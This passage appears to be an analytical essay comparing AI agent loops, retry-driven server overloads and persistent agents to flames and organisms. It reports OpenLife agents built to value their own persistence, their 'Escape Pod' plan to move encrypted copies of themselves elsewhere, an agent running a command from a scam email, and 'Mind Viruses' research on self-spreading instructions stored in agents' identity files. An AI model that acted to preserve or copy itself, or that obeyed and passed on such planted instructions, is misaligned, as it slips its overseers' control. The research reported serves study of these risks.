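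The styles are also more like Bénard cells than flames, because they form by themselves as long as the program keeps supplying turns. A candle needs a match, but the debates in self-play reached similar regions from 20 different topics without anyone pushing them there.

### When an agent can stay silent

Anthropic also ran the Claude Opus 4 conversations with either copy able to end the exchange at any time. These conversations lasted only about seven turns. The copies still discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they ended the conversation naturally before the blissful stage of emoji and meditative silences, which they had reached when they had no way to stop. In this version the messages had some effect on whether the exchange continued, and they mostly helped to end it.

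Moltbook, the social media site for AI agents, allows a larger test because agents there can ignore comments. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) studied 223,316 comments from the site's first week and found that only 9.6% received a direct reply. The median delay for those replies was 4.55 seconds, and 98% arrived within five minutes. A comment with no reply after five minutes was therefore unlikely ever to get one.

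A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose two agents are talking and each message gets a reply with probability p, independently of the others. The exchange then continues for at least n more messages with probability pⁿ, and on average for

p / (1 − p)

more messages. If p is 0.096, that is about a tenth of a message. If p is 0.99, it is 99 messages. We don't know how many messages Ash and Flux sent, but if they averaged 200 tokens, there were about 300. For an even chance of lasting that long, p would have to be about 0.998. An exchange between two agents can go on for days only if silence is very unlikely at every step.

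A candle flame is much sturdier than a conversation between two agents, because enormous numbers of molecules are reacting at any moment and it makes no difference if some don't. The conversation depends on a single chain of replies, so it ends when either agent fails to reply, unless something restarts it.

In a group, several agents may answer the same message, and if each message drew more than one reply on average, a discussion could in principle spread like a fire. On Moltbook, discussions usually died out quickly. In threads with at least one comment, the original post received 5.57 direct replies on average, each of those comments received 0.153, and each reply to a comment received 0.008. Only 0.006% of threads reached a depth of five. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise describes the site's early activity as agents reacting in parallel, with little sustained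 conversation.

Eziz points out that the site's ranking of posts, its moderation or the scheduling of the agents could produce this pattern, so the figures don't show that AI agents can't hold a conversation. People don't answer everything either. In a sample from six Reddit forums, 36% of comments received a reply.

The comparison with flames also depends on whether a message's content affects its chance of a reply, and there are signs that it does. Comments in casual, social communities on Moltbook received replies 11% of the time, against less than 2% in technical and philosophical ones. But different agents may gather in different communities, which could explain the difference, and Eziz sorted the communities by keywords in their names. A better test would change the message while keeping the agents and the site the same.

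### How close the nine-day exchange comes to a flame

The relay between Ash and Flux falls between these cases. No program guaranteed a fixed number of turns. Each agent had an instruction to respond whenever the other posted, so if one had posted nothing, the other would have had nothing to answer. Each message therefore helped to bring about the next.

The exchange also seems to have been bistable. With the same agents, instruction and budget, nothing would have happened until somebody asked the first question, which acted as a match. Once started, the exchange kept going. If a message had been lost, each agent could have waited indefinitely for the other. By contrast, an exchange with guaranteed turns cannot stay stopped while its program is running.

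(The stopped state may not have been entirely stable. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to look for anything that needs attention, which could restart a stalled conversation. So could the job that Flux set up to look for messages. Both kinds of scheduled task often failed during the study, however.)

On this evidence, the relay is a self-maintaining pattern, though it depends heavily on the instruction. The instruction is a little like a wick, since the exchange needs it but doesn't produce it. An agent that must answer every message will answer a dull one as readily as an interesting one, so the content of the messages does little to keep the exchange going, although the follow-up questions may have helped.

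To test whether the conversation depends on the instruction, one could delete the instruction from the agents' files and contexts after a hundred messages. If the agents stopped, the instruction had been mostly responsible for keeping them going. If they carried on, the earlier messages would be enough to elicit new ones, and the exchange would be considerably more like a flame. Shapira and colleagues don't report such a test.

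A case from Anthropic's offices may come closer, because nobody seems to have asked for the conversation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop run by an agent called Claudius, with a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. The two had a channel for discussing business, but staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had been chatting all night about things like "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, both agents kept announcing a final achievement or conclusion.

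Anthropic does not say whether Claudius and Cash could leave a message unanswered. If they could, their grand announcements helped to keep the chat going, which made it like a flame for a night. If the harness required an answer to every message, the chat belongs in the same category as the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic does report that more forceful prompts eventually stopped the CEO's nightly rambling, so a change in an outside constraint was enough to end it.

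### Whether the exchange produces different parts

A system is differentiated only if it produces its own distinct parts. When two agents in conversation have different jobs, the difference usually comes from outside the system. Ko and Geiping assigned their agents the roles of supporter and opposer. Anthropic used the same underlying model for both of its agents, making one a shopkeeper and the other the shopkeeper's boss.

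Such differences often shrink as agents converse. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents with assigned roles, most of them involving a transaction. Depending on the model and the setting, an agent gave up its role and began to mirror its partner in up to 70% of conversations. For reasoning models, the rate was 32.8%. The mirroring tended to appear after seven or more turns. Requiring the agents to answer in a structured format reduced the rate to 9%.

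A developing embryo begins as a single cell and produces different tissues, such as nerves, muscle and blood. In the echoing conversations, by contrast, the designers supplied two roles that tended to merge during the exchange, and a further outside constraint was needed to keep them apart. The same thing happened with Claudius and Cash, whose late messages were almost interchangeable even though one was the boss and the other the shopkeeper.

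The coordination skill and the scheduled job that Ash and Flux made are the best candidates for distinct parts. They are separate structures, stored separately on disk. They could also contribute in different ways, the skill by steering what the agents write and the job by making sure that Flux sees Ash's messages. By the 2009 wording, this exchange is closer to being differentiated than a candle flame is, and the job is somewhat like the rim of wax that a flame shapes and then benefits from.

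But it isn't clear that the skill or the job helped keep the exchange going. The agents were exchanging messages before they made either one, and the standing instruction already required them to reply. To show that the job contributed, someone would have to delete it and see whether the exchange became slower or more likely to stop.

For closure, the skill would also have to help keep the job in working order, say by telling the agents to check that it is running, and something that depends on the job would have to help maintain the skill. One could test this by deleting each in turn and checking whether the agents restore it. Shapira and colleagues report nothing like this. When scheduled tasks failed during their study, a person typically noticed and restarted them.

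## Retry cycles and overloads that sustain themselves

Ash and Flux kept exchanging messages because each had an instruction to reply and neither had an effective limit. Many agent programs similarly lack an effective limit in their code, so even a single agent can repeat one step indefinitely. Engineers also use the word "loop" for an overload in which clients keep resending requests because the server responds too late, and the resent requests delay it further. Both kinds of loop waste computing, but in the overload alone, the repeated attempts sustain the delay that causes them.

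### Code that repeats because nothing stops it

Hou and colleagues define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other agent steps without an effective stopping condition. "Infinite" here means only that the loop has no reliable limit, so it may well end after three rounds.

The main example is code from a project called Bisheng that lets a model search the web. When the model outputs a search request, the code adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model outputs something other than a tool call. The developers set no maximum number of searches and no timeout, so only the model's output determines whether there is another round. Each round also lengthens the conversation, which makes the next call more expensive.

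A second, simpler case comes from a project called LiteRAG. A planning program requests a plan from a model, and if it can't parse the response, it discards the error and requests another. If the model kept producing malformed plans, the program would keep making paid requests.

Hou and colleagues wrote a program that searches source code for such loops without running it. The program scanned 6,549 Python projects and reported 74 possible failures. Two of the researchers inspected each one and confirmed 68, in 47 projects (less than 1% of those scanned). The largest groups were unlimited retries (17), unlimited tool calls (16) and agent conversations without a turn limit (14).

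The true number is probably higher, because the researchers found seven loops their own scan had missed when they checked the extra warnings from two other methods. But this kind of scan shows only that a loop has no reliable limit, and most of these loops may never have run for long. It can't establish whether a particular model would stop searching after two rounds, or detect an agent that makes no progress because it keeps rewording the same useless search.

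Hou and colleagues also left out the exhaustion of shared infrastructure. This matters because a retry rule with a sound cap can still contribute to an overload that lasts for hours. Each client stops after three attempts, but new clients keep the overload going.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues gave this pattern its current name in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a temporary problem (the trigger), such as a surge in demand, pushes a system into overload, and a sustaining effect keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering and operations research already knew such problems well.

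*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common metastable failures are. It describes 22 of them at 11 organisations, including one case from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. The paper also attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to metastable failure. Some of these classifications are judgement calls because the reports often lacked detail.

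Operators often accept the risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the database can support 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, about its October 2025 outage, describes a fairly clear case of an overload that sustained itself. Late on 19 October, a software defect made the DynamoDB database service unreachable. Another system needed DynamoDB to renew its leases on the physical servers it managed, so those leases began to expire. Engineers had restored the database's addresses by 2:25 the next morning. The second system then tried to renew a huge number of leases, but the work took so long that attempts timed out, and it queued more. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".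 At 4:14, nearly two hours after the original problem had ended, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

A long outage doesn't necessarily sustain itself. GitHub had an outage in August 2026 that lasted almost eight hours. In a passage quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026), the company attributes it to a new peak in traffic and a mistake in its automatic scaling, after which one failure led to others. The company describes a failure that spread, but showing that it was metastable would also require evidence that it continued after traffic had fallen back.

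### A server with two lasting states

Suppose clients send 700 new requests a second to a server that can handle 1,000. If a client gets no answer within ten seconds, it sends its request again, making at most three attempts in total. The server handles requests in order, including those whose clients have stopped waiting. Normally every answer arrives promptly, so no client retries.

Now demand rises to 1,500 requests a second. The backlog grows by 500 a second, and after 20 seconds it contains 10,000 requests, or ten seconds of work. From then on, every answer arrives after the client has stopped waiting, so each new request leads to three attempts. When the surge ends and demand returns to 700, the server receives

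700 × 3 = 2,100 attempts a second.

The server works at full speed, but none of its work helps any client, and the backlog grows by 1,100 requests every second. If the surge had lasted only ten seconds, the backlog would have peaked at 5,000, no client would have timed out, and the server would have caught up in about 17 seconds.

Let C be the server's capacity, d the demand from new requests, and n the number of attempts per request. The server can stay healthy if d is less than C. Once overload begins, it lasts as long as nd is greater than C. Both states are therefore possible when

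C/n < d < C

In this example, that means any demand between about 333 and 1,000. Below 333, the server can handle three attempts for every request, so the backlog shrinks until answers arrive on time and the retries stop. (Charapko (2024) uses a similar server with a capacity of 1,000 that recovers only below 500, which fits the formula with two attempts per request.)

Recovery can still be slow. Ten minutes of overload at 1,100 excess attempts a second adds 660,000 requests to the backlog. If demand then drops to 300 requests a second, the backlog shrinks by only 100 a second and takes almost two hours to clear. Restarting the server and discarding the backlog is much faster, but clients whose requests were discarded will soon time out and resend them. For ten seconds after the restart, attempts would arrive at 2,100 a second, enough to build a new backlog of 11,000. A similar effect may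 be one reason the AWS engineers limited incoming work as well as restarting machines.

The assumption that every answer comes too late is extreme. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second, with a demand of 9.5, a nine-second timeout and three retries. After a surge, the queue stayed full for at least another ten minutes. The server recovered quickly when demand was reduced to 8, whereas by the formula, demand would have to fall below 2.5. A queue of about 100 requests takes this server ten seconds to clear, only slightly longer than the timeout, so a slightly shorter wait probably gets many answers back in time.

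Alvaro and colleagues also point out that the same queue without retries never has two lasting states. It drains if demand is below capacity and fills up if demand is above it. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that metastability requires feedback in its model, but also shows that feedback isn't enough. A plain queue has feedback because its length depends on its earlier length, yet it has no second lasting state.

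### The same thing in servers for language models

The software that runs a language model also has a queue, and agents that call it often retry. Zhang and Wang (*Cancellation Is Not Enough*, 2026) tested vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, with three models. New calls arrived at 60% of capacity, and clients made up to four attempts at each, so attempts could reach 2.4 times capacity. They raised demand to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, lowered it again, and kept sending calls for 12 minutes.

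With retries off, all three models recovered during those 12 minutes. With retries on, none of the calls that arrived in that period received a complete answer within the 14 minutes allowed. Having the server drop a call when its client gave up raised the share of answered calls to between 13% and 38%, but it didn't restore normal service in any run. Each retry went to the back of the queue, and the retries that the server started typically had less than half a second left before they timed out. When the server was not dropping calls, allowing only a small number of retries restored normal service, and so did attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same call.

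An overload can also sustain itself without retries. An agent sends its whole conversation with every call, so the server saves time by storing its intermediate results for the text it has already processed. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports that a typical call in the middle of an agent's session took about 0.15 seconds to process with the stored results and about 2 seconds without them. Storage is limited, so the server discards the results it has used least recently. When too many sessions are active, it discards each session's results before that session's next call and has to recompute them. Every session then takes longer, so even more sessions are active at once.

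Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of 90-minute tests. Both runs in a pair had the same ordinary sessions arriving at the same times, but one also had five minutes of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the extra sessions became persistently slow. In two pairs both runs did, and in one neither did. Ordinary fluctuations can therefore make the server persistently slow without a surge, though a surge makes this much more likely.

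They estimated that a slow server could catch up only if fewer than about 0.013 new sessions arrived per second, although a healthy one could usually handle 0.035. The worked example has a similar gap, between 333 and 700.

In seven of the 11 slow runs that had received extra sessions, the server remained slow after all of those sessions had finished. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, saw the same thing with different software. They added a ten-minute burst of short sessions. When they terminated the short sessions at the end of the burst, service recovered within two minutes. When they let the short sessions finish, ordinary sessions accumulated and kept accumulating after the last short session was over.

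### Why the overload is more like a flame

One can tell the two kinds of loop apart by removing the original fault and seeing whether the trouble continues. If LiteRAG's planner fails because the model keeps leaving out a bracket, the loop ends as soon as an answer includes the bracket and the plan parses. The number of earlier failures doesn't matter, because they did not make the next one more likely. In the server example, the overload continues after the surge ends because earlier attempts are still delaying later ones.

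The planner's loop is therefore a cycle, like the water cycle. Code outside the loop ensures the next round, and the cause of the failure is also outside it. Having two lasting states isn't enough for self-maintenance, since a light switch has two as well. The same is true of the planner, which can be either idle or looping on the same computer with the same code.

The overload does help to maintain itself. With the same demand, capacity and retry rule, it can be healthy or overloaded, just as identical candles can be lit or unlit. The surge acts as the match. Late answers cause retries and retries make answers late, much as burning supplies the heat for more burning. New requests are the wax, since the overload dies out if clients stop sending them. (In the model by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, clients can retry without limit, and the overload continues even with no new requests at all. Each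 round, the server handles three requests and three retries replace them.)

Flames and overloads can also be stopped in similar ways. Blowing away a candle's hot gas puts it out at once, while cutting off new wax stops it only after the remaining wax is used up. Huang and Liu found that limiting new sessions rescued only one of seven matched slow runs, whereas suspending some sessions already in progress rescued all seven within minutes.

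Bisheng's web search is harder to classify, because the model processes all the earlier searches before producing its next output. If a long series of searches made another search more likely, the loop would partly maintain itself, as the exchange between Ash and Flux seems to have done. One could test this by deleting the earlier searches from the conversation and checking whether the model stops. Hou and colleagues also found 19 loops in which the growing conversation could fill the context window. If an overlong conversation caused an error, and the code added that error to the conversation and tried again, each attempt would help cause the next failure.

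Many agents that share a model provider can also overload it together, even if each agent's retries would be harmless alone. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes agents that all wait the same fixed time after an error and then retry simultaneously, which exceeds the provider's limit again. Its demonstration simulates 100 simultaneous switches to a backup provider that accepts only 15 requests a minute.

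### Whether queues, timeouts and retry rules maintain one another

A flame can last without closure, and so can an overload. For closure, the parts that steer the overload would have to produce or repair one another. In the server example, people supply most of them:

| Part | Effect | Where it comes from | After the overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | Determines when a client gives up | Programmers | Unchanged |
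| Retry rule | Determines how many attempts follow | Programmers | Unchanged |
| Order of service | Puts new requests behind old ones | Programmers | Unchanged |
| Backlog | Makes answers late | The overload | Gone |

The first three are constraints, but they don't depend on one another. If someone deletes the retry rule, the backlog drains and the timeout stays at ten seconds. If someone restores the rule a year later, it works as before. A wick also remains after the flame goes out.

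*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly how the server and the clients' retry program interact. Each tends to return to normal on its own. The server works through its queue, and the retry program removes requests from its list as answers arrive. After a surge, each one's recovery hinders the other's, because retries lengthen the server's queue and the server spends its time on retries of requests it has already answered. The two parts disturb one another, but neither builds or repairs the other. They would stop disturbing one another if the server handled new requests before retries, or if clients waited longer after each failure.

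The best candidate for closure is the loop between the server's backlog and the clients' list of unanswered requests. Clients retry the requests on the list, which lengthens the backlog, and the backlog delays the answers that would shorten the list. But new demand, not the backlog, adds entries to the list, and with a limit of three attempts every entry soon expires. The backlog only delays their removal, so it does less for the list than a ribosome does for the enzyme it makes. The backlog is also not clearly a constraint, since the server uses up the requests in it by handling them. It is more natural to treat the backlog and the list as one pattern of delay that makes a single contribution to its own persistence.

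Some systems change their own rules under load. After the October outage, AWS planned to improve a mechanism that limits incoming work based on queue length. In September 2026, Uber described a system for preventing and containing retry storms. These rules regulate load as a thermostat regulates temperature, and they are meant to end an overload. For closure, an overload would have to restore the rules that sustain it, for example by bringing back a retry rule that someone had deleted. In the incidents that Huang and colleagues collected, engineers often changed the rules to stop the overload, and in several cases the change helped end it.

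## Persistent agents and agent swarms

A persistent agent has a better claim to closure than an overload because it can rewrite some of the files that guide its behavior, whereas an overload does not change the timeouts and retry rules that engineers wrote and that sustain it. The hardest case to classify is OpenLife, a project in which Masumori and colleagues kept six agents running for about twelve weeks in the spring of 2026.

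### Six agents on a budget

An OpenLife agent works in sessions. A timer wakes it, the harness loads its files into a language model's context, and the agent posts online, writes or talks to the other agents until the session ends. The designers assigned no tasks and set the agents up to value their own persistence. They also gave the agents a budget to pay for model calls, and the researchers count an agent as dead when its money runs out.

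The first agent's timer woke it every five minutes. Dozens of times a night, it reread its files and went back to sleep, at a few cents a time, which used up most of its daily budget. The researchers then lengthened the interval. The agent took the name sami and rewrote its identity file around the message "To the next self who wakes up: good morning." Masumori and colleagues conclude only that a threat to an agent's persistence can change how it describes itself, and they don't treat the episode as proof of a stable identity. Later they let the agents set the wake-up interval themselves.

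The greeting makes sense given how an agent learns about its own past. In *What It's Like to Be Told Good News*, a post on its blog, sami describes finding out that a workshop had accepted one of the group's papers. It learned the paper's history from files from an earlier session and the news from an email sent by ne, another of the six.

The agents were also supposed to cover their own running costs. Around day 79, sami turned its essays into a short book and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money an OpenLife agent earned outside the tasks the researchers had set, but it came too late to help. The original plan was to give the agents $600 and let them run until it was gone, and no agent earned enough to keep going. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents, which weren't yet good at sustained work of their own choosing, and the internet,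 where phone checks and CAPTCHAs block non-human users. From 9 May, the researchers paid a "basic income" of $15 a day.

People also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures, and added new programs and tools while the agents were running, often at an agent's request. A seventh agent, kei, applied changes to the code under human oversight.

The agents' failure to earn money counts against the idea that they maintain their own energy supply, but not against closure. A patient on a feeding tube still has organs that maintain one another. A candle flame does more than the agents to maintain its supply, because it melts and vaporises its own wax, while nearly all of the agents' money arrived whatever they did.

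### Which files maintain one another

An OpenLife agent's memory is a graph whose nodes are short statements and whose links mark relations between them, such as cause or motive. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links. Background programs use the language model to add statements, judge how strongly they are related, and prune the graph. Other programs use the graph to revise a policy file, which has guidance on how to act, and to suggest edits to the identity files.

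| Part | What it steers | What changes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory graph | What the agent recalls in a session, and revisions of the other files | Programs that record and reorganise what happened |
| Policy file | How the agent acts | A program that looks for lessons recurring across episodes |
| Identity files | How the agent describes itself and what it cares about | The agent, partly on suggestions drawn from the graph |
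| Wake-up interval | How often sessions happen | At first the researchers, later the agent |

Each of these can meet the two conditions for a constraint. A different identity file leads to a different session, and the session doesn't use the file up. An agent may edit the file during a session, but the harness has already loaded the old version, so the edit takes effect in the next session.

The memory graph and the policy file help produce each other. The program that revises the policy looks for patterns in recorded experience, and the policy influences what the agent does, which is recorded as new experience. The graph and the identity files are related in much the same way. Suggestions for the identity files come from patterns in memory, and an agent that describes itself as a writer will presumably write more and form more memories of writing.

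The policy and identity files could also maintain each other directly, since both guide the sessions in which the agent can edit either file. Masumori and colleagues don't give an example of this.

The wake-up interval depends on the policy and identity files because they steer the session in which the agent changes the interval. The timer doesn't write anything, but it determines how many sessions run each day, and so how fast memories build up and money is spent. With a five-minute interval, sami could afford to do little except wake up. Like many enzymes, the timer contributes only by changing rates.

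So on a fairly generous reading, the four parts form a closed set. The memory graph is a problem for a stricter reading, because the 2015 definition requires *direct* dependence, meaning dependence at the last step in producing something. For a new memory, that step is a call that turns the record of a session into linked statements. The model's weights and the harness steer that call, but the policy file steered only the session before it. The memory graph therefore depends directly on the policy file only if we count the session and its recording as one process. The same problem arises for proteins when a biochemist discovers another folding step, so it may lie more in the definition than in OpenLife.

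None of the six agents could run without weights that a company had trained and servers that somebody else maintained. Even nyx, which ran on a local model, had not trained that model. This dependence doesn't rule out closure, which allows outside constraints. The weights help to maintain the files, much as plants help to maintain people by supplying vitamin C, but the files do nothing to maintain the weights.

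*A Matter of Time* (2026) says a claim of closure is weaker if a supposedly internal constraint turns out to be dispensable, if the system can't regenerate it, or if the experimenter or host supplies it. All three conditions raise some doubt about closure in OpenLife. An agent might run quite well with last month's policy file. It might be able to rebuild a deleted identity file, since the memory graph contains statements about identity, but Masumori and colleagues don't describe an attempt. People also supplied the first wake-up interval and made repairs. If they repaired the programs that update the graph, they did part of the maintenance that closure requires the system to do itself.

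*A Matter of Time* also recommends reporting how strong each kind of evidence is instead of a plain yes or no. For OpenLife, the evidence is strongest for the claim that the accumulated files make a difference. The researchers measured how easily the agents could be told apart by what they wrote when nobody had messaged them. The agents were almost indistinguishable in early April, but much easier to tell apart from mid-May through June. They already used four different model families in early April, so their separate histories probably account for much of the change. In conversation on Discord they remained hard to tell apart, rather like the agents in *Echoing* that began to mirror their partners.

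### Files that go out of date

The blocking test is hard to apply to files. A policy file stays unchanged on the disk when someone switches off the program that revises it, whereas a bacterium's enzymes break down and are not replaced when its ribosomes are blocked. *Computation as Organisation* (2026) holds that constraints degrade and organisation collapses without a continuing exchange of energy, but a file on an unplugged disk stays intact for years.

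OpenLife's programs prune links from the memory graph, but if they stopped, the graph would stay as it was. An agent's "death" also leaves all its files in place. A new payment would bring the agent back, whereas food can't revive an animal that has starved to death.

Files decay physically, since disks fail and memory chips lose their charge. Data centres deal with this by keeping spare copies and correcting errors automatically. The agents take no part in that work, so any maintenance they do concerns the files' content.

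A defender of closure can reply that content goes out of date. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from the harness, the code around an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was running out of context, so engineers built context resets into the harness. Such code assumes that a model can't do certain things, and the assumption can become wrong when a better model arrives, even though the code hasn't changed. An agent's own files can also go out of date. After liv, one of the OpenLife agents, ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact. A contact's trust rating becomes misleading if a scammer takes over the account.

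The definition of dependence partly supports this reply, because it covers only the aspects of a constraint *that matter for its role*. For a trust rating, that aspect is its accuracy, and keeping the rating accurate takes continued work.

But a policy file differs from an enzyme in two ways. It goes out of date only because something else has changed, whereas an enzyme breaks down even if its surroundings stay the same. The agent also continues to follow an outdated file, possibly in the wrong direction, while a broken enzyme stops catalyzing its reaction.

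Some living things also decay slowly. Bacterial spores can survive for decades with almost no metabolism, and nobody concludes from this that bacteria lack closure. But a spore that germinates becomes a cell whose parts wear out and need replacing, whereas an agent's files don't start to wear out when the agent resumes running.

In *TerraLingua*, Paolo, Warner and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated world where agents have limited lifespans but the artifacts they make persist. The artifacts outlast the agents that maintain them, which is roughly the reverse of an animal, whose body outlasts most of the molecules in it.

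To measure how much upkeep an agent's files need, an experimenter could start two copies of an agent from the same files, freeze the policy file in one, and let the other revise it as usual. If the frozen copy's memory graph became less useful over the next month, the graph would depend on revision of the policy. The experimenter could then freeze the graph instead and see whether the policy got worse. Masumori and colleagues describe their project as a proof of concept and ran no controlled comparison of this kind. It seems safe to say only that the files, which can exist without one another, need one another to stay useful.

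### Whether software can have closure at all

Some philosophers would object that closure needs the right kind of material process, and that rewriting text isn't one. The opposite view is common in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems. Christopher Langton, one of its founders, wanted to create "life-like behaviors within computers and other artificial media". The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had already described life as a self-producing organisation, whatever it is made of. Masumori and colleagues work in this tradition.

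Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) argue in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* that autonomy is a material concept and "not merely organizational". They start from Kauffman's cycle of work and constraints, and add that a cell has to act on its surroundings to stay intact. For example, it pumps ions out through its membrane because otherwise water would flow in and burst it. The pumping takes energy from the cell's metabolism, which in turn needs an intact membrane. A model that leaves out energy can reproduce the circular pattern of production, but it doesn't show why the parts of a cell can't do without one another.

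OpenLife has a real energy flow, since its servers use electricity, and its budget has real effects, because the calls stop when the money runs out. That makes it more material than most of the computer models of 2008. However, the agent's files don't channel the electricity that keeps them intact. They affect how the agent spends its money, which pays for more calls. A cell gets energy and builds itself through the same chemistry, while in OpenLife a payment system written by people connects these two processes.

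Moreno and colleagues write that if people made a truly autonomous system, its being alive would matter more than its being artificial. They also point out a difficulty in designing one. A system that always behaves as its designers specified isn't autonomous, because its own actions don't shape what it is. If its actions do reshape it, it is no longer quite the system that anybody designed. OpenLife falls somewhere in the middle, because its agents rewrite their identity files but run inside a harness that people wrote and kept changing.

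Bishop and Nasuto (2026) go further in *From Maps to Metabolism*, a paper about consciousness, where part of their case is that no computation can have closure. They rely on Rosen's closure to efficient causation, which the mathematical biologist Aloisius Louie later worked out in more detail. According to Bishop and Nasuto, Louie proved that this closure is all-or-nothing, so adding mechanical parts to a machine one by one never produces it.

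Bishop and Nasuto also revive John Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Calling a voltage "1" is an interpretation, and in their view a computation exists only relative to someone's interpretation. They consider a reply by Kanai, who accepts this about the labels but points out that the voltages affect one another whether or not anyone labels them. They agree about the voltages, but answer that "the right causal organisation" is still an abstract type that somebody has to pick out, and that two systems could share it even if only one of them has a metabolism and so has anything at stake.

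They don't think living material is enough either. Nasuto helped to build a robot controlled by living rat neurons in a dish, and they report that it showed no sign of agency of its own. They say it lacked the organisation of a whole organism that maintains itself. They allow that a non-biological system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious. Both sides treat organisation as essential, but they disagree about whether one can describe the relevant organisation without mentioning metabolism.

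The rainstorm argument works well against a simulated bacterium, whose simulated enzymes don't speed up any real reaction. It works less well against an agent's memory file, because the file is a real physical pattern on a disk, not a simulated one. That pattern changes which voltages occur in the next call, even if no person ever reads the file.

The argument from Rosen depends on his definition. OpenLife clearly fails it because the weights come from outside, but Montévil and Mossio's definition allows that. Researchers also dispute whether Rosen's closure is beyond computation. In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a way to express it in the lambda calculus, a standard formal language for computation. This makes it harder to rule out software by mathematics alone, though it doesn't make a running program alive.

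The wording of the 2015 paper doesn't rule out software either. Montévil and Mossio describe processes as changes in open systems away from thermodynamic equilibrium (quoted in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, 2020), and a computer turning electricity into heat is such a system. If closure marks the step "from a flame to a cell", as *Life as Plasmas* (2026) puts it, then a set of files that really did maintain one another would have completed part of that step, with the physical upkeep left to the data centre. Whether to call that closure is partly a choice about words, but a cell would still differ because it does both kinds of upkeep itself.

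### Swarms that end with their task

A large team of agents might seem closer to an organism than a single agent, since it has more parts and can divide the labour. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led 999 helpers. The agents received 60 statements to prove, 47 lemmas (smaller results already proved), and a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work.

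This division of labour is partly circular. The lead's assignments direct the helpers' work, and the helpers' notes presumably influence the lead's next assignments. For a day or so, the assignments and notes may have kept each other up to date.

The main product can't be circular, though. A lemma is a bit like a constraint in an organism, because it steers the proof of a later statement and is still there afterwards. But an organism's constraints must depend on one another in a circle, and lemmas can't, because a valid proof never relies on its own conclusion. If lemma A depends on B and B on C, then C can't depend on A, and Lean, the language the agents used, rejects any proof that tries. The dependences therefore run in one direction, from simple results to the final theorem.

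The proof also didn't help keep the team going. It didn't repair the database or pay for more computing, and the team had no further work once it was complete. A short life doesn't by itself rule out closure, since adult mayflies often live for a day or less. But a mayfly's organs maintain one another during that day, whereas the agents' work went into the proof. Part of the motivation to continue also came from outside the team. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders, about one every hour and a half, that gave the time remaining and encouraged it to keep going.

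Other large teams have had similar limits. A researcher directed an earlier team of dozens of agents, which proved the same theorem in 11 days. In August 2026, Anthropic had several swarms each build a text-based fantasy game, and every swarm stopped after 12 hours, whatever state its game was in.

The six OpenLife agents are a better candidate for closure at the level of a group, because they built institutions to keep one another going. They sign records of one another's memory to confirm that each is still the same continuing agent. They also designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which the group must agree that an agent's computer has died before an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere. An agent restored this way might later help to restore the others. But each agent can run for weeks without this help, so the agents depend on one another less than organs in a body do, and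 mainly in emergencies.

### Ideas and habits that spread

In a group of agents, an idea can outlast any one task or conversation by spreading from agent to agent. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one set-up, an "infected" agent exchanged messages with a fresh one, and the harness then wiped both agents' contexts. The idea could survive only if the new agent had written it into a file. Newly infected agents then met fresh ones, for up to ten rounds.

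The researchers bred these ideas by having a language model vary the wording and keeping the versions that spread best. The best place for an idea turned out to be the identity file, which the harness loads at every waking. In tests with ideas that told agents to carry out some action, 88% of infected agents stored the idea there, and they passed it on in 55% of their meetings. The other 12% used a different file and succeeded only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought the subject up. The average chance of passing an idea on was therefore

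0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

If each infected agent meets more than 1/0.50, or about two, fresh agents, the number of infected agents tends to grow exponentially.

Ideas often changed as they spread between agents. One message began by praising America's technology and its role in the agents' existence, but several meetings later it was about the importance of Linux and a common type of processor. The rate of infection hardly fell as the content changed. The versions that kept their content mostly did so by telling agents to copy the text word for word.

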